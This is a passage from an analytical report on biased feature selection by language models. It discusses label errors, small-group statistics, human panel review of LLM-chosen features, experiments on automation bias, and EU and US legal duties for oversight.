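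FairAgent weakens the argument that group fairness cannot be achieved with closed models. The language model's weights stay hidden, but the system has labelled records, a numerical limit and a downstream model that it can retrain. It also measures the gap between groups as it searches, which the agents in the skin cancer study often did not do. The language model could still suggest the wrong sensitive attributes, and the system would then equalise results between the wrong groups. A hospital that chose name-based selection to keep its records private would have to run the agent on its own computers and control what the agent sends to the language model.

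### Missing labels, small groups and features never collected

Many institutions don't record the group labels that these methods need. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Sharma shows how such estimates can hide a proxy. Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to a group is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. A postcode where 95% of people belong to the group then appears to be only 86% group members. An analyst can lower the threshold to compensate, but this doesn't work for testing postcode itself if the estimates use addresses.

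Wrong labels can also make a performance gap look smaller. In the two-feature example, the credit record gives 90% accuracy for applicants born in the country and 60% for those born abroad. If the bank's labels were wrong for a random tenth of each group, the bank would measure about 82% and 58%, and report a gap of 24 points instead of 30.

Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If a model is right about 75% of a group and the bank tests it on 100 members, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 1,900 members. Comparing many lists makes the problem worse because the best score is partly luck. If 20 lists were all truly 75% accurate for the group and their errors were independent, the best would appear to be about 83% accurate. The effect would be smaller with real lists because they overlap, but it is why step 7 includes a final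 test.

This particularly limits methods that use a language model's scores as a prior. These scores help most when there are few rows, as in the leukaemia data with 189 patients. With so few people, nobody can reliably measure whether the scores help or harm a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

Finally, all of these methods can use only the columns the institution already has. In the two-feature example, if the bank never recorded payments into savings clubs, no list, correction or agent can raise accuracy above 60% for applicants born abroad. A language model could suggest what else to record, since that requires only a description of the task. But its suggestions may be weakest for people about whom little is written, and the bank would still have to collect the new information and test whether it predicts repayment.

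## Human review of the chosen features

Jeong and colleagues suggested putting a human in the loop, especially in safety-critical fields, but did not test the idea. In the simplest version, a doctor or loan officer reads the language model's list of features before anyone trains a prediction model on those features.

### The argument for review

The case for such a review rests on three premises:

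1. Users of a closed language model cannot train its bias away.
2. The resulting errors fall on people who cannot easily contest them.
3. A feature list is short enough for a person to read.

Although users cannot retrain a closed model, they can compare several feature lists and correct the downstream model, as described earlier, if they have records of outcomes by group. So the first premise shows that the list needs a check, but not that a person has to read it. The premise is strongest where an institution has no outcome data, but a reviewer there would have little to go on except the feature names.

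The premise about contesting errors is the strongest, particularly for features that the selector left out. A patient with a wrongly low risk score may never get a follow-up test, and may not know that a model was involved. US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, but those reasons come from the features in the model. An applicant may learn that their credit history was too short, but not that the lender ignored their payments into a savings club. The choice of features also affects everyone the model scores. These points justify checking the features carefully before the model goes into use, though they don't show that reviewers would find the mistakes.

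A list of features can be short enough to read if the reviewer counts names instead of model inputs. The hospital data of Jeong and colleagues had thousands of inputs, but they came from 148 names. Selecting 30% of those gives about 44, which a person can read in a few minutes. To notice an omission, the reviewer must also read the other 104. Nobody can do this for 20,000 genes. Review is also hard when an agent writes the whole program, because users may not see the design choices that affect fairness. Richter and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap".

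### A review at a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop heart failure within five years, and a closed language model has chosen 20 of the hospital's 148 features. The hospital has past records with outcomes, so it trains a trial model and convenes a panel of a cardiologist, a nurse, a statistician and a patients' representative. The table shows part of what the panel sees, with invented figures. The last two columns give the change in AUROC within each sex when a feature is added to the other 19.

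| Feature | Language model's choice | Stated reason | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Chosen | Risk rises with age | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Postcode | Chosen | Reflects access to care | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Past referral to a cardiologist | Chosen | Suggests existing heart trouble | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Past pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy | Rejected | Applies to few patients | 0.00 | +0.03 |

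The panel keeps age, although it is a sensitive attribute, because it improves predictions for both sexes and has a clear medical meaning. It removes postcode, which reveals a lot about patients and doesn't improve predictions. Past referral is predictive only for men, perhaps because doctors refer women less often for the same symptoms. The panel keeps it for now and asks the hospital to check how referrals happen. The panel also adds pre-eclampsia, even though it almost perfectly identifies patients who have had it as women, because it improves predictions for women, whom the list serves worse.

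The hospital then has to train and measure the model again, because each feature's effect depends on the others. It also has to report how many patients each figure is based on, since a gain of 0.03 could be noise. If the results for men or women are still below a minimum that the hospital set in advance, the panel can ask for new data or stop the project.

The model's stated reasons take little extra effort to collect because the LLM-Score prompt already asks for them. As GPT-3.5's faulty arithmetic showed, these reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at a score, so the panel should treat each one as a claim to check. For example, if the reason given for choosing postcode is that it "reflects access to care", that reason is useful if it leads someone to test whether this is true at this hospital.

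The hospital should record:

- the language model's exact version, the date, the full prompt and every score, including those of rejected features;
- the results by group before and after the panel's changes, with the number of patients in each group;
- the decision on each disputed feature, who made it and why, including any dissent.

The model's version matters because a provider's update can change its behaviour without any visible change in the customer's own code, as Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. After an update, the hospital can repeat the feature selection and compare the new list with the old one.

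Common software may not provide what the panel needs. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) used hiring data to audit eight tools that build prediction models automatically. Very few showed fairness measures by group, most did not let users meaningfully override fairness decisions, and the tools often kept no record of fairness-related actions.

### What the names reveal

Some problems are visible in a list of names, and others appear only in data.

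| Problem | Can a reader find it from the names? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive attribute on the list | Yes | A simple search |
| An obvious proxy, such as postcode | Usually | A test for proxies |
| Several weak proxies that are strong together | Rarely | Predicting group membership from the whole list |
| A feature that works for one group only | No | Performance by group |
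| A useful feature left out | Only with the rejected names and knowledge of the group | Selection within each group |
| A feature that staff record differently for different groups | Only with knowledge of the institution | A study of how staff collect the data |

A program can find the sensitive attributes as well as a person can. People contribute more when they know how the records were made. In the hospital example, a nurse might know that patients who insist on a referral are more likely to get one. But even an expert cannot tell from the name "past referral" that the feature adds 0.04 for men and nothing for women. Similarly, the skin cancer classifiers' near-random performance on the darkest skin showed up only in results by group.

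A reviewer can also identify a sensitive attribute correctly and then make the wrong decision about it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) reports a lab experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a model's predictions. Predictions that used gender-specific information could reduce the average gender disparity in the final decisions. One possible reason is that people rely on their own assumptions when a prediction leaves that information out. If doctors will adjust a risk score before acting on it, the panel needs to review their decisions as well as the scores.

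### Experiments with biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Reviewers prone to it may approve a biased list of features just because a capable model produced it. Researchers have tested how people respond to biased advice in hiring, lending, justice and medicine, but mostly in decisions about individuals.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose more people from one racial group than from the other. The AI recommendations were simulated, with moderate levels of bias based on tests of real language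 models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

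Participants' choices matched those of the moderately biased AI almost exactly. Even some who rated its advice as poor shifted their choices towards it. Kyra Wilson told HR Dive, a trade publication, that people accepted the AI's biases unless the bias was obvious. But when the AI was severely biased, participants still departed from its advice only about a tenth of the time.

The design made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could use its advice as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw only one scenario at each level of bias, and nobody can recognise a pattern of discrimination from one case. A reviewer with results broken down by group would see the pattern directly. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand appeared to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but none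 of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Telling professionals about the bias did not solve the problem in a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

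The researchers told the last group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender. Participants still followed the discriminatory AI as often as others followed the fair one. Without an AI, participants favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. Bias by nationality remained even with the fair AI.

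These professionals often overrode both AIs, partly to suit their own preferences, but they did not override the discriminatory one more often. Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI, since their pay depended on how well the people they chose performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI. In its own summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

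Studies of courts give mixed results. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants in one lab study changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice, while judges in another study followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes decisions the judges would have made without the tool. In a study of sentencing, race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, in a pattern that suggested bias against Black defendants. Overrides can therefore introduce bias as well as correct it. But another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

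Reviewers' attention can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

The best evidence in favour of review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could look at an AI's list of 100 candidates before searching the CV database, or ignore the list. The researchers divided women's chance of being contacted by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

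| Candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, if contacted automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own search, ignoring the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' own search after looking at the AI's list | 0.88 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters made the AI's list fairer by this measure even though the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. They made it fairer still when they could add their own candidates. This supports letting a feature panel add rejected features instead of only approving or deleting the chosen ones.

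However, recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, based partly on the job's difficulty and industry, so the differences may partly reflect the jobs. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, without adjusting for qualifications. The researchers inferred gender from first names for about 36% of the CVs and could not determine it for another 23%, but the trends held when they used only self-reported gender.

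### A chart of each feature's contribution

Reviewers might do better if they could see which features cause a gap. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, propose a chart for this. Let S be the gap between two groups on some measure of performance. The analyst shuffles the values of feature j among people, which destroys its information, and measures the gap again. After K shuffles, the contribution of feature j is

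iⱼ = S − (1/K) Σₖ Sₖⱼ

where Sₖⱼ is the gap after the k-th shuffle. If the gap is 12 points and falls to an average of 7 when the analyst shuffles postcode, then postcode contributes 5 points. The chart cannot include rejected features, because the model does not use them.

The researchers tested the chart with 48 lay people who decided whether to grant parole to people in a modified version of the COMPAS data. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both the advice and the chart. The advice was equally often right and wrong for each group, and the charts showed random numbers instead of a real model's bias. Average accuracy stayed near 60% in all three conditions, but the gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates shrank.

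| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With AI advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The last column assumes that each participant is right 60% of the time regardless of race, and that half of the decisions concern each racial group. With only four decisions per group, luck alone produces a large gap, which shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The researchers concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not matter. But the expected gaps are so close to the measured ones that the experiment provides little evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

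Explanations can also make people trust bad advice. Daish and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted an AI's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but became no more accurate. A language model's fluent reasons for choosing postcode as a feature could have the same effect on a hospital panel.

None of these experiments asked people to review a list of features. Reviewers of such a list make one decision for many patients, have more than four minutes, and can look at results for whole groups, all of which could help them. But the task is also more abstract, since a reviewer who removes a column never meets the patients it affects. An experiment could test this task directly by giving panels lists with known faults and varying whether the panels see results by group.

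### Which features people consider fair

Even with complete information, a panel may disagree about whether a feature is fair. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 people about features used to predict reoffending. The survey asked about eight properties of each feature, such as its relevance, its reliability and whether people can control it. A person's answers predicted with over 85% accuracy whether that person would call the feature fair, but there was considerable disagreement between people. Two reviewers may both object to features that people cannot control and still disagree about whether a defendant can control who their friends are.

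Gaudeul and colleagues asked professionals how important each characteristic was for choosing an applicant. Interview score, income and education came first, followed by age and nationality, and then gender. Sixty percent preferred German applicants, but both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These answers concern preferences rather than fairness, but they suggest that a panel's membership could affect its decisions.

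A hospital can limit this problem by choosing its rules before the panel sees the list. For instance, it could keep a proxy only if the proxy has a medical explanation and improves results for the worst-served group by a set amount. The panel would still have to judge what counts as a medical explanation, but it could not invent a new standard for each feature.

### Conditions for a useful review

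Defenders of human review can reply that many of these experiments tested untrained people with little time and no power to change the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that oversight is first a problem of organisational design and then one of interface design. Its conditions for effective oversight include giving reviewers a clear role, training with cases known to be wrong, authority to override without harm to their careers, and the right information when they decide.

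Interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment support some of these conditions. The thirteen professionals interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A hospital that wants its panel to refuse a bad list must therefore give the panel written authority to do so, and should not make it answer to the manager whose project depends on approval.

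Training with known errors also lets the hospital measure reviewers' accuracy. Suppose 2 of 20 features are harmful, and a reviewer catches half of them but also rejects a third of the harmless ones. The review then removes one harmful feature and six harmless ones, and may leave the model worse for everyone. The hospital can plant faulty features in practice lists, count both kinds of mistake, and decide whether the reviewer helps.

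Reviewing a feature list also cannot replace oversight of individual decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who step in for exceptions, and people over the loop, who set goals and look at overall results. A feature panel is mostly over the loop, so it can oversee large numbers of patients but notices harm to individuals late. Doctors still need to be able to question a patient's score, and the panel needs to hear about their objections.

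### Legal duties in December 2026

European law gives human oversight a formal role. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

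*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the overseer's task includes protecting fundamental rights as well as dealing with errors of accuracy. The paper also raises the question of whether the overseer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. For example, a provider might aim for equal accuracy for men and women, while a hospital cares more about finding the same share of heart failure cases in each group.

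Article 14 covers a system in use, after someone has chosen its features. Earlier choices fall mainly under other parts of the Act. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, and Annex IV requires them to document their main design choices and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The hospital panel's record would help meet both requirements.

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer have grounds to keep it. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

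The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus changed more than the deadlines, so institutions need to work from the amended text.

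The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to review a credit or health model's features. For credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts which features a model may use. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, unlike race or sex, if it does not count old age against an applicant. The same law also requires creditors to give refused applicants specific reasons.

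Checking a credit model for differences between groups can be difficult, because federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex. Exceptions include mortgages and lenders' tests of their own compliance. The law on features that look neutral but have unequal effects is also less settled than it was. In April 2025, the president directed federal agencies by executive order to give such cases low priority.

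Health regulators have come closer to requiring a review of features. From May 2025, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The duty to identify tools covers inputs that measure those characteristics, so a tool that uses only a proxy such as postcode could fall outside it, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.
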